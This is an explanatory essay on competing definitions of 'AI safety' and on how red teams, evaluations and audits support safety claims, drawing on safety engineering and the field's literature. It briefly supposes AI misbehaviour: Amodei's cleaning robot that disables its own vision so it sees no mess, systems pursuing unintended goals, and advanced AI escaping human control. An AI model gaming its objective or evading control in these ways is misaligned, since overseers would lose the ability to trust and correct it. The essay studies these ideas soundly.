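# The meaning of "AI safety", and what red teams and algorithmic audits count as safe

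## The terms and what any claim of safety has to specify

AI safety is both a field of research and a quality that people claim or deny for particular AI systems. The term has no agreed definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus in practice about what makes a research topic part of the field. They think the boundary matters because it affects which researchers count as experts and get a hearing in political debate. Without an agreed definition, two people can agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about whether it is safe. Suppose a bank's website has a chatbot that answers questions about loans. One tester spends a month trying to get instructions for a chemical weapon out of it, gets none, and calls it safe. Another accepts that result but calls the chatbot unsafe because it gives worse advice to customers who write in Spanish.

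The meaning of "AI safety" has also changed over time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the phrase to mean reducing the risk of accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poorly designed machine-learning systems. At the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government convened at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI. Governments also set up AI safety institutes, and in November 2024 bodies from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). In 2025 the emphasis turned to security, and the British government renamed its institute the "AI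 Security Institute" in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

### Five things to specify

Anyone who calls an AI system safe has taken a position on five matters, stated or not:

- which harms they mean
- who would suffer those harms
- what object would cause them: a model, a system or an organisation
- what level of risk is acceptable
- what evidence shows that the risk stays within that level

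The list is an organising device made for comparing definitions, and no standard or published framework stands behind it.

A claim of safety has to specify which harms it covers. Amodei and colleagues illustrated accidents with an imaginary cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is the faster way to clean, or disables its own vision so that it finds no mess. They said they strongly supported work on privacy, security and fairness, but treated accidents as a separate class of problem. If the bank's chatbot gives bad advice in Spanish, a reader of their paper could call the failure a fairness problem or, since the designers presumably did not intend it, an accident, and the facts of the case do not settle which label is right.

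A claim of safety also has to specify who is harmed, because an average can hide harm to one group. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey of assessment methods written for the Center for Democracy & Technology (a civil-rights nonprofit in Washington), discusses the Gender Shades study of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph of their face. The study's researchers compared error rates across combinations of gender and skin tone instead of relying on a single accuracy figure for all faces, and they credit this choice with leading three major providers to shrink the gaps substantially.

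A safety claim has to name its object because the same harm can start in different places. A model is the trained software that turns an input into an output. A system includes the product around the model, such as its filters and interface. On a sociotechnical view, it also includes the people who use it and the rules they work under. Bogen describes a study of a hospital AI system in which nurses turned out to play an important part, interpreting the system's recommendations and passing them on. A test of the model alone would have missed their role. An assessor may also examine the organisation, for instance by checking whether a company keeps the technical records that the EU's AI Act requires. The 2016 agenda sorted safety problems by where in the technical design process something went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of these problems with real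 cases to show what such a scheme leaves out.

An acceptable risk is a combination of likelihood and severity that someone with authority has judged tolerable in a given use. In American employment law, a common test of a hiring procedure is whether one protected group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. The 80% figure is a human choice, and Bogen warns that such a threshold may not be meaningful. She still wants evaluators to set their threshold before they run the test. Otherwise, an unfavourable result is less likely to lead to action, and the assessor can more easily explain it away.

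People can disagree about evidence even when they agree on the rest of a safety claim. Bogen describes the fairness monitoring of Upstart, a lending company. The monitor and the company were trying to establish whether Upstart could use an equally accurate model with less disparate impact, meaning a smaller disadvantage for particular groups of borrowers. They agreed on the harm, the group and the object, but reached an impasse over how the measurements should account for statistical uncertainty.

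With all five parts filled in, the first tester's verdict is that the bank's chatbot as deployed, with its filters on, does not expose the general public to a greater danger of chemical attack, because it gives a would-be attacker no more help than a search engine would, judging by one tester's month of attempts. This version is much easier to dispute. A critic can object to the reliance on a single tester or to the search engine as the benchmark, and can see at once that the claim does not cover the advice in Spanish.

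### Evaluation, red-teaming, audit and assurance

Most of the evidence for claims of safety comes from activities that go by four names. A restaurant kitchen can illustrate all of them.

An evaluation measures or judges what a system does, or how well it does it. In the kitchen, reading the fridge thermometer is an evaluation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a safety evaluation as an assessment of how capable a system is of producing harmful outputs, such as hate speech.

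Red-teaming means deliberately probing a system for failures, often as an adversary would. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use the word more narrowly, for tests in which the attacker plays an ill-intentioned user and works from a threat model (a statement of who might cause harm, with what means, access and aim) that closely mirrors real use. A red-teamer in the restaurant would order at the busiest hour, mention a nut allergy once, and check whether the meal contains nuts.

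An audit is an independent assessment against stated expectations, done to hold someone else accountable. For example, a health inspector audits a restaurant against the food code. The term covers more than one activity. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, distinguishes the bias audit, which checks only for bias, from the regulatory inspection, which broadly checks compliance with regulation or norms.

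Assurance is activity that gives other people justified confidence in a claim about a system or an organisation. The claim may be only that a system behaves as its developers intend or say it does. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) describes this kind of check. A restaurant's hygiene certificate, for example, assures diners who will never see the kitchen, but it is only as reliable as the inspection behind it.

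People often use these words interchangeably. Bogen notes that "auditing" and "assurance" usually imply some independent analysis, while what others call "evaluation" can use nearly identical techniques. "Red-teaming" causes particular trouble because people ask for it with two different aims. Some want to discover unforeseen harms, which calls for a broad mix of testers working freely in realistic situations. Others want to know whether a particular safeguard holds, which is better tested by specialists in the behaviour they are trying to elicit, perhaps with a fixed protocol for counting how often they succeed. A law that requires "red-teaming" without specifying the aim leaves the developer to choose between the two.

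### Scope and independence

Bogen proposes placing each assessment on two scales instead of relying on its name. Scope is how narrow a question the assessor asks. Independence is how little control the assessed organisation has over the questions, the systems examined and the publication of the findings. Both scales are continuous, but she divides them into rough grades for convenience.

Exploratory work has a broad scope and no fixed list of harms. OpenAI, for example, told the red-teamers of its GPT-4o model to "carry out exploratory capability discovery" as well as to test existing safeguards. Exploration can turn up problems that nobody thought to list, but outsiders have no standard for judging whether the search went far enough. An organisation that explores its own product can avoid the topics that would embarrass it most, and then cite the exercise as grounds for release.

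Structured assessment tests a system for a fixed list of harms. The organisers of a public red-teaming exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference, gave participants 21 categories, including bad arithmetic, political misinformation and demographic stereotypes. A shared list makes it easier to coordinate many testers and to compare organisations. However, it also gives a company an excuse not to look for other harms, and the list may omit harms that the company's product causes.

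Focused assessment studies one harm using several methods. One of Bogen's examples is research on the tools that American courts use to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Academics and advocates began with statistics and went on to explain more fully how the tools perpetuate unfairness. Such work is slow and expensive. It also has no settled method, so an organisation can neglect an important aspect of the harm and still claim to have investigated it, and that claim is hard to contest.

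The narrowest grade, specific assessment, measures one defined quantity or checks one defined requirement. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools, in which the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. A number is easy to compare and can trigger a legal duty. But the auditor learns nothing about harms the formula doesn't measure, and a company that works to improve the number may neglect the cause of the disparity. Bogen also points out that a quantitative metric does not guarantee rigour.

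Evaluators who are independent of the developer are usually more credible but have less access to the system. A developer's own staff know the system best and can examine it before release, when changes are easiest. But they depend on their managers for resources and for permission to share what they find, and Bogen cites research showing that companies often fail to act on bad results from internal evaluations. Bringing in outsiders does not necessarily solve these problems. METR, a research organisation that has worked with leading developers to test their models, said in 2024 that people should not mistake that work for meaningful oversight.

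Moderate independence usually means an outside assessor under contract. The contract gives the assessor access to documents, personnel and unreleased products, but an assessor who hopes for more work may soften the findings. How far a reader can trust the audit depends heavily on the contract's terms and on what is disclosed, as two audits of hiring software show. HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA to examine its video-interview assessments, then made readers accept a legal agreement before they could see the report. The report did not disclose how much influence HireVue had over the wording. Another company, pymetrics, hired academics who published their contract, protocol and budget. It paid their university through a research grant before they delivered any results, and the contract barred it from editing or suppressing the findings, except to protect proprietary information. Other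 scholars still criticised that audit for an apparent conflict of interest. Both companies could truthfully say that outsiders had audited their software, but the pymetrics arrangement gives a reader much better reason to trust the result.

Journalists, academics and advocacy groups often have the most independence, and sometimes work without the knowledge of the company they study. They can choose their own questions and publish their findings. But they can usually test only the public version of a product after its release, when harm may already have occurred, and they may not notice when the company changes the product. They may also draw the wrong conclusions from a system's outputs, which can pass statistical tests for bias even when the system relies on unacceptable stereotypes that only an inspection of its internal workings would reveal.

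Specificity and independence vary somewhat separately, so a company can run a very narrow test on itself, and an outsider can explore without limits. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk about the same framework, Bogen (2025) placed Local Law 144 at high specificity and medium to high independence, and companies' exploratory red-teaming before release at broad scope and low independence. The hiring audit is good at comparing employers and poor at finding new forms of discrimination. Red-teamers inside the company may find a new problem early enough to fix it, but outsiders have less reason to believe them if they report no problems. For Bogen, which approach is better depends on what it is meant to do.

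An assessment's position on the two scales mainly helps specify two of the five parts of a safety claim, the harms and the evidence. It does little to specify the acceptable level of risk. An exploratory exercise has no pass mark, so a team that finds nothing alarming has not shown that the risk is below any stated level. For clarity, Bogen also leaves out of the grid what is being assessed and whether the assessment happens before or after release. A company that scores its own model for toxic language would therefore fall in the same corner, specific and low in independence, as a company that checks whether its own engineers kept the required records, although the first learns about a model and the second about an organisation.

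## Safety as freedom from unacceptable risk

Safety science is the discipline that identifies hazards and reduces risk in systems such as aircraft, railway signals and chemical plants. Its definition of safety predates the debate about chatbots: a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. The definition specifies which harms count, but people must decide what level of risk is acceptable for each use.

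### How engineers apply the definition

Engineers can combine likelihood and severity into a single number. *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter of an engineering text, defines risk as the expected value of the severity of harm, and traces the definition to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre. Suppose one plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills one person, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that kills a hundred. Both carry a risk of 0.001 deaths a year. The neighbours may still fear the second plant more because a single accident there would kill far more people, a difference the expected value doesn't show.

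The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, a standard for electrical and electronic equipment that performs safety functions. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005) explains the method using a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover to clean the blade, an interlock cuts the motor and applies a brake. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, which might show that the brake must act before the cover has opened more than 5 mm and stop the blade within a second. They then assess the risk to determine how reliable the interlock has to be. This depends on how severe an injury could be, from a bruised hand to a lost one, and how often the operator is exposed to the hazard. If, hypothetically, the interlock failed once in 10,000 lifts, an operator who lifted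 the cover ten times a day, 250 days a year, would be exposed to a running blade about once every four years, while one who lifted it once a month would be exposed about once in 800 years. The same interlock might be reliable enough for monthly cleaning but far too unreliable for cleaning ten times a day.

IEC 61508 grades these reliability targets into "safety integrity levels". IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the part of the standard containing its definitions, also limits how strict a target any single system can claim. For equipment that works continuously, the strictest target is an average of one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. For equipment that seldom has to act, it is one failure in 100,000 demands. IEC concedes that nobody can, in general, calculate the probability of systematic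 failures, which come from mistakes in design rather than from worn parts. It lets engineers claim the target anyway if they have met all of the standard's requirements, so the claim rests partly on how carefully they worked, not only on measurement.

The standard also does not specify which level a particular safety function needs. That depends on what risk is tolerable. Electropedia's *tolerable risk* (2013), an entry in IEC's online dictionary, ties this to "the current values of society". Johnson, in *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*, lists almost the same wording among the standard's own terms. A newer entry on energy storage, Electropedia's *safety* (2023), adds that people should define intolerable risk case by case.

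People can accept one risk and reject another of the same likelihood and severity, as a comparison of smoking with rail travel shows. *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, a free online course from the Open University, cites estimates of about 100,000 deaths a year from smoking in the UK and about 12 million smokers in Britain. That gives each smoker a yearly risk of dying from smoking of about 1 in 120, though the figure is rough, partly because some of those who died had already given up. If 12 million rail passengers ran the same risk, the railways would kill about 270 people a day. No government would let the trains run, yet cigarettes are legal and millions of adults buy them. Smokers mostly endanger themselves and at least began by choice, whereas passengers have handed control to an operator they pay to carry them safely. These are reasons to judge the two risks differently,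 but they don't change the size of either. Someone who wants cigarettes banned can agree that the risk is about 1 in 120 and still consider it unacceptable.

British regulators use a framework for such judgements. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for sites with major accident hazards, divides risks into three regions. The highest risks are unacceptable, and the lowest are broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The scheme began with nuclear power and spread to other industries, but a guide to nuclear risk available from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, says that the same limits do not apply everywhere.

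AI has no settled limits of this kind. *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from Northwestern University's CASMI centre, lists several conditions under which someone could call an AI system safe: it causes no harm, it does more good than harm, it causes less harm than whatever it replaces, or it might do so in future. Driverless cars that killed half as many people as human drivers do would meet the third condition but fail the first.

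### Habli's definition of AI safety

Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, applies the engineers' definition to AI almost unchanged. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Habli also offers a positive version that replaces "freedom from" with "protection from", because people have to keep adjusting their technology and working practices to stay free from the risk. Most of the paper examines each concept in the definition and shows where AI makes it harder to apply.

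He begins with two awkward properties of AI itself. One is under-specificity, the gap between what people want from a system and what they manage to specify. Engineers normally test a product against its requirements, but an AI system's requirements are incomplete. The other is opacity, meaning that nobody can fully explain how a large neural network arrives at its output.

The word "use" makes context relevant. Habli treats safety as a property of the whole system in its surroundings, which matters to anyone who tests a model alone. The surroundings include other software, hardware, the physical environment, people and even politics, as when a hospital relies on a diagnostic tool because it is short of staff. An AI system also contains some of its context, in the form of stereotypes and biases from its training data.

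An AI system can cause harm directly, as when a car steers itself, or indirectly, as when software advises a doctor who makes the decision. The original cause can also be far removed from the harm. Habli gives the example of an unsafe medication recommendation that comes from marketing material in a model's training data. Investigators would struggle to trace the recommendation to that source, but engineers can still stop such a failure from spreading by adding backups and monitoring to the design.

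Habli classifies harm by intent, treating unintended harm as an accident and malicious harm as a security event. A surgeon's incision is neither, because the surgeon intends the wound and the expected benefit justifies it.

To assess risk, an analyst needs a specific hazard, such as a car misreading a "slow down" sign in fog. Identifying such hazards is difficult but feasible for a system with a single purpose. But developers of general-purpose models often avoid stating a purpose, and the companies that deploy those models usually can't see enough of the model or its data to estimate how likely harm is. Habli also considers risk a social construct rather than an objective quantity, and says it is shaped by uncertainties that are hard to put into numbers.

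For Habli, whether a risk is acceptable also depends on who is judging it and what else they consider. He wants the people who bear the risk, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision and to hear about the benefits as well as the dangers. Nobody can be certain that a system is free from unacceptable risk, so a developer should state how confident it is and why. He recommends doing this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

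The definition leaves open which harms count as safety harms. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, an earlier version of the paper, Habli (2024) wanted AI safety to consider diverse harms "from social bias to physical accidents". In the 2025 text he calls discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions significant "regardless of whether they fall within the scope of AI safety" or of responsible AI more broadly. The definition is worded identically in both versions. Two engineers could adopt it and still disagree about whether a lending system that disadvantages women is unsafe.

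### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that this uncertainty is part of a longer change in the word's meaning. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who introduced it in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. Concepts can widen in two directions, as his example of bullying shows. In the 1970s, researchers used the word for intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. It later crept vertically to milder acts, including unrepeated and unintended ones, and horizontally to new kinds of behaviour, such as adults shunning a colleague or abusing someone online.

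To show that safety has crept, Fearnley and Habli start from the definition used in safety science, for three reasons. First, many writers already treat AI safety as a branch or descendant of safety engineering, and AI researchers have adopted many of its methods. Second, industrial standards such as IEC 61508 and its automotive offshoot ISO 26262 embody the definition, and regulators often accept compliance with such standards as evidence that a company has met its legal duties. Third, safety engineers broadly agree on what "safety" means, at least at a high level, so later changes are easy to see by comparison.

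They attribute the creep mainly to the technology. Older systems followed fixed rules within one industry, which limited the kinds of harm they could do. AI systems adapt, talk with their users and operate across whole societies, so they can cause harms that a nuclear plant or a braking system could not.

The horizontal creep has added two kinds of harm. One is systemic injustice, which is damage to whole communities or institutions, such as discrimination or the erosion of democracy. Fearnley and Habli give two examples of this broader usage. The British government's AI Safety Institute listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the harms relevant to safety, and the Ada Lovelace Institute asked in a 2023 report for an "expansive" definition that included even poor working conditions in the AI supply chain. The other kind is existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI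 escapes human control and causes extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. Whether existential risk belongs at the centre of the field is a separate dispute. Fearnley and Habli count it as a new category because the worry extends beyond death to humanity's loss of agency and of the ability to create a worthwhile future.

The vertical creep concerns health. According to Fearnley and Habli, safety engineers used to count injury, death and severe psychological damage such as trauma, but considered anxiety, loneliness and low mood too mild to count. Researchers now propose safety benchmarks that measure a chatbot's effect on its users' mental health, or that test for offensive language partly because of its effect on readers. Fearnley and Habli think concern for vulnerable people has driven much of this change. A conversation that wouldn't bother most adults may harm someone who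 is already depressed, and a system that personalises its replies may find and exploit that vulnerability.

They see two benefits in the wider concept. It encourages developers to consider the whole range of harms, how those harms interact, and the people and institutions around a system as well as the data and the model. It also forces developers to be explicit. An engineer writing a safety argument for a pump could assume that "harm" meant injury, but a chatbot developer has to state which harms the argument covers, why they matter and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

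The main drawback of defining safety this broadly is conflict within the field. Fearnley and Habli quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the Bletchley Declaration stretched safety to include "Pretty much all values under the sun". They also cite the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retrain workers who had lost their jobs. Both fear that a field with so many duties will do none of them well, and that its name will stop meaning anything definite. Other researchers keep their distance from the field because they do not want to be associated with the movements behind the interest in existential risk. Another danger is "safetywashing", in which a company presents a general improvement in its model's abilities as progress on safety, which is easier when "safety" covers nearly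 every good quality a model could have.

Fearnley and Habli follow Haslam in regarding concept creep as ambivalent, and they decline to say whether this creep is progress or regress. They reject both extremes, because the word is useless in practice if everything is a safety issue, and a strict return to the old definition would miss real damage. They ask researchers and policymakers to state which conception of safety they are using.

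### How much depends on the baseline

Fearnley and Habli arguably compare two communities instead of following one concept through time. Aircraft engineers may use "safety" today exactly as their predecessors did, while AI researchers who never shared that usage mean something broader. Fearnley and Habli partly concede this in a footnote, explaining that they also track the move from safety in general to AI safety in particular. They rely on selected documents, mostly from 2023 or later, and do not count how often people used the word in either sense. Their evidence shows that influential people now use "safety" broadly, but it is weaker evidence that the meaning changed gradually, as Haslam's term implies.

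Of Fearnley and Habli's findings, the one on systemic injustice holds up best when the baseline changes. Official engineering definitions of harm vary, but none includes discrimination. Two Electropedia entries for *harm* (both 2013) cover damage to people's health and to property, but one adds the environment and the other livestock. In its 2005 introduction, IEC counts damage to property or the environment only when it leads to injury or ill health. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* does mention that society may want to control risks that offend its "collective sense of equity and fairness", such as major disasters and genetically modified organisms. But fairness there is a reason to regulate a hazard more strictly, so an unfair decision that injures nobody would still not be a harm. Fearnley and Habli claim only that safety engineers treated injustice as peripheral,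 and the definitions support that.

Existential risk is a weaker example of creep. Extinction is death on the largest possible scale, and death has always been the central harm in safety engineering. The event is new only in its size and in how speculative its likelihood is. What counts as creep also depends on the baseline. Fearnley and Habli quote a study which found that AI safety practitioners are generally interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events. Anyone who started from that group's usage would consider existential risk part of the original meaning and the addition of bias the creep.

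The vertical creep depends most on which harms the baseline includes. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the same York group with Habli among its ten authors, describes the traditional concern as physical harm, with psychological factors at the edge. Against that baseline, trauma is a new kind of harm and the creep is horizontal. Fearnley and Habli, by contrast, include severe psychological injury in their baseline, so everyday distress becomes a milder degree of a harm engineers already recognised. Habli writes that system safety had recently come to include damage to psychological health and to the environment. *Risk of What?* links the inclusion of environmental harm to the climate crisis, which has nothing to do with machine learning. The engineers' definition was therefore already widening before AI put pressure on it, and new technology cannot be the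 whole explanation.

### Psychological harm in, systemic harm out

*Risk of What?* considers where the boundary of AI safety should be, a question Fearnley and Habli do not address. Fearnley and colleagues want AI safety to cover physical and psychological harm, but not systemic harm as such.

Their case for including psychological harm starts from social media. Studies had linked the platforms to depression, disordered eating and self-harm among young people, and legislators responded. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological", and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have banned manipulative systems likely to cause either kind. AI systems can do similar damage. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate gave chatbots a set of prompts about eating disorders, and 23% of the prompts drew responses that promoted the disorders.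 The damage can also be less direct. A study of Dora, an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service, warned that clinicians could burn out faster if the software left them only the hard cases.

The draft defines psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, which is broad enough to include frustration. An irritating chatbot is not necessarily unsafe, though, because the risk must also be unacceptable. To show that existing methods can handle psychological harm, Fearnley and colleagues draw a bow-tie diagram, a standard engineering tool. The unwanted event, a chatbot's toxic reply, goes in the middle. Its causes, such as poor monitoring by the developer, go on the left, and its consequences, from minor upset to serious psychological harm, go on the right. Engineers then add preventive controls between the causes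 and the event, such as more adversarial testing, and controls that limit the damage between the event and its consequences, such as a cap on how much a person can use the chatbot. The diagram is only an illustration and doesn't include likelihoods, which would be hard to estimate.

Fearnley and colleagues exclude systemic harm for two reasons. The practical reason is that risk assessors have to identify, analyse and evaluate a harm, and they cannot do any of these reliably for systemic harms. The erosion of democratic norms, for example, takes years, depends on politics and economics as much as on any product, and cannot be detected by inspecting a single output. The conceptual reason, which Tasioulas and Albergotti also gave, is that a discipline responsible for every undesirable outcome would have no clear subject. Fearnley and colleagues assign the remaining social, political and economic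 harms to the broader category of ethical AI, and regard safety as necessary but not sufficient for an ethical system.

The practical argument is weaker than they need it to be, because they group very different harms under "systemic". Discrimination is on their list, and the impact ratio in New York's hiring audits already measures one sign of it, though nobody can confidently calculate a chatbot's contribution to the decline of democracy. The argument also relies on the limits of current methods. By their own account, safety engineers once lacked ways to assess environmental damage and developed them with help from other disciplines. Fearnley and colleagues recommend the same for psychological harm. Anyone making the practical argument would need to show that systemic harm, at least in its measurable forms, is different in principle.

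The boundary between safety and ethics is also hard to maintain. "Physical" and "psychological" describe what happens to a person, while "systemic" describes how a harm arises and spreads, so one event can be both. If a diagnostic tool misses more cancers in Black patients, a systemic bias has caused physical injury. The words "as such" partly resolve this, because they allow Fearnley and colleagues to count the missed cancers as physical harm and leave only the injustice to ethics. But much of what remains under ethics also causes distress, which is a psychological harm. Fearnley and colleagues mention families wrongly denied care and people falsely accused of owing money, and reasonably suppose that the victims suffered psychologically. By the same reasoning, a Spanish-speaking customer who loses money through a bank chatbot's bad advice has suffered an economic harm, which belongs to ethics,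 and also a safety harm if the loss distresses her.

The best reply is probably in Habli's own paper, where Habli calls it "counterproductive" to consider safety in isolation from fairness and equity, because a risk is always acceptable or unacceptable to somebody. Suppose the diagnostic tool misses 2% of cancers overall, but 1% among nine-tenths of the patients and 11% among the remaining tenth. Even if the only harm is physical, whether that risk is acceptable depends on whether the assessor may consider how it is distributed. An engineer who leaves equity to a separate ethics review has already chosen to judge the risk by the average.

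The proposal survives only as a division of labour. In *AI Safety*, Habli and McDermid (2024) ask their fellow engineers whether the safety community can realistically extend its work to cover intangible harms. A team that knows how to analyse interlocks and warning lights has no special competence in electoral politics, so its certificate on that subject would be worth little. That is a good reason to limit what safety engineers sign off, but it does not by itself show that the harms they cannot assess fall outside AI safety.

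## The dispute over which harms AI safety covers

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think AI safety should cover every harm that AI causes, including harms that engineers have no methods to assess. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI systems. Research to reduce bias in lending software qualifies, and so does research to prevent AI-assisted terrorism.

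The definition still leaves out much of what people call AI ethics. It excludes questions of legitimacy, such as what gives a welfare agency the right to let an algorithm decide claims, because these arise even if the algorithm harms nobody. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also exclude work that values transparency for its own sake and work on using AI to improve life, for example through new forms of political representation. They allow a project to belong to several fields because it can serve several purposes.

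### What researchers profess and what they practise

Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the manifest concept, which people believe they are applying when they use a word, from the operative concept, which determines how they apply it. For example, a restaurant guide might define "good value" as quality for the price but give the award only to cheap restaurants. Harding and Kirk-Giannini claim that AI safety researchers profess something like the Safety Conception but often work with a narrower one, the Catastrophic Conception, on which the field is exclusively or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems.

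The four definitions they cite as evidence for the professed concept fit the Safety Conception rather loosely. Amodei and colleagues wrote of unintended behaviour and treated fairness as a separate class of problem. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University limits its definition to unintended behaviour, which arguably excludes the deliberate misuse of a system that works as designed. The American AI Safety Institute referred only to "advanced AI". Wikipedia's definition comes closest, since it covers accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, but the article adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. Researchers may well profess a concern with harm in general, but these definitions do not show that they profess to count every harm.

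As evidence of the operative concept, Harding and Kirk-Giannini mostly quote how people and organisations describe their own work. On the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their ideas, the main reason given for the site's existence is the danger that powerful, misaligned AI poses to civilisation. A 2024 paper with several prominent authors describes "the AI safety problem" as a threat to humanity's survival or its control over its own future. These quotations show that influential people define the field narrowly, but they are still statements of what people profess. An operative concept is the one people use when they make decisions, such as which papers a conference accepts or whom a ministry invites to give advice, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer little evidence about such decisions. Other researchers have looked more closely at what the field does.

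### What the field works on

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, examined mostly peer-reviewed research to see whether it matched the popular association of AI safety with existential risk. They searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers on AI or machine learning that also contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search ended on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. They discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, that did not give the need for safe AI as a motive, or that applied only to one narrow domain, which left 383 papers.

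Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, for example when an image classifier performs badly because some of its training pictures are mislabelled. The second largest concerned a lack of monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing why a model reached its decision, and the third concerned mistakes in specifying what a system is for. The middle of the list included systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend, and learning agents that try dangerous actions to find out what happens. Deliberate attacks and changing conditions were less common. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", contained the papers that directly discuss existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of safety work on other technologies.

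Their search terms partly explain this result. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, and many people who write about noisy labels may not consider themselves AI safety researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they omitted most preprints and all forum posts, which are central to the communities most worried about catastrophe. A more basic problem is that their categories describe technical faults, which do not reveal what harm a researcher fears. Someone studying systems with unintended goals may be worried about warehouse robots or about human extinction. The review is also awkward evidence for the Safety Conception, because the literature it describes looks more like engineering than like a field that covers every harm. Privacy violations appear under two of the eight headings, but neither discrimination nor misinformation has its own heading.

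In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh addressed part of the sampling problem by adding 1,397 papers from individual researchers and from organisations such as Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long focused on catastrophic risk. They compared the enlarged set of 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. One author labelled every paper from its title and abstract. The safety papers still dealt most often with misspecified systems, including poor modelling choices and unreliable benchmarks, so the technical emphasis did not result simply from leaving out preprints.

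Words about catastrophe appeared mainly in the safety papers, and words about injustice and racial disparity mainly in the ethics papers. Both groups studied unexplained decisions, weak benchmarks and malicious use, but they often studied the same problem for different reasons. For example, when the data a system receives begin to differ from its training data, safety researchers tend to ask whether its performance will fall, while ethics researchers tend to ask whether it will become unfair. The safety abstracts have become more like the ethics abstracts over the years, although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may recently have made scientific prose more uniform.

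Researchers on the two sides do not often write papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from 12 AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords to label each as safety, ethics or mixed. Only 609 were mixed, and by their measure 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The divide looks less severe when each author's papers are taken together, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used both vocabularies. Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that the camps depend heavily on a few people to connect them, as the best-connected 1% of authors account for 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of that dependence comes from the shape of the network, whichever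 camp each author belongs to.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how one part of the field sustains itself. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, that grew around existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions). They analysed the community's web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. To illustrate the effect, they imagine a student who meets these ideas in a reading group, chooses a career because of them, and later builds language models at a technology company while still reading the same forums. The Future Fund, the grant-making body of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also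 helped sustain the community by paying for many of its projects in 2022. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt, but the community continued.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the study by Ahmed and colleagues as evidence that AI safety practitioners generally want to prevent long-term catastrophes. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the study identified the community partly by its ideas, and members of a network organised around existential risk will naturally care about existential risk. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine the AI ethics community in any depth. Their study is more useful for explaining how a narrow usage of "AI safety" can dominate public debate when so few peer-reviewed papers discuss extinction. The people who use the term that way have their own forums, funders and routes into influential jobs.

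*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper for a conference in August 2026, describes a less unified field in its abstract. Based on a study of safety experiments, collaboration networks and job advertisements, it calls AI safety a "space between fields", where universities, companies, non-profits and governments exchange expertise and money, and it describes the ambiguities of AI safety as productive. If this is right, a single definition, broad or narrow, would take away something the participants find useful. The abstract gives no sample sizes or numerical results, so this account is more a hypothesis than a finding.

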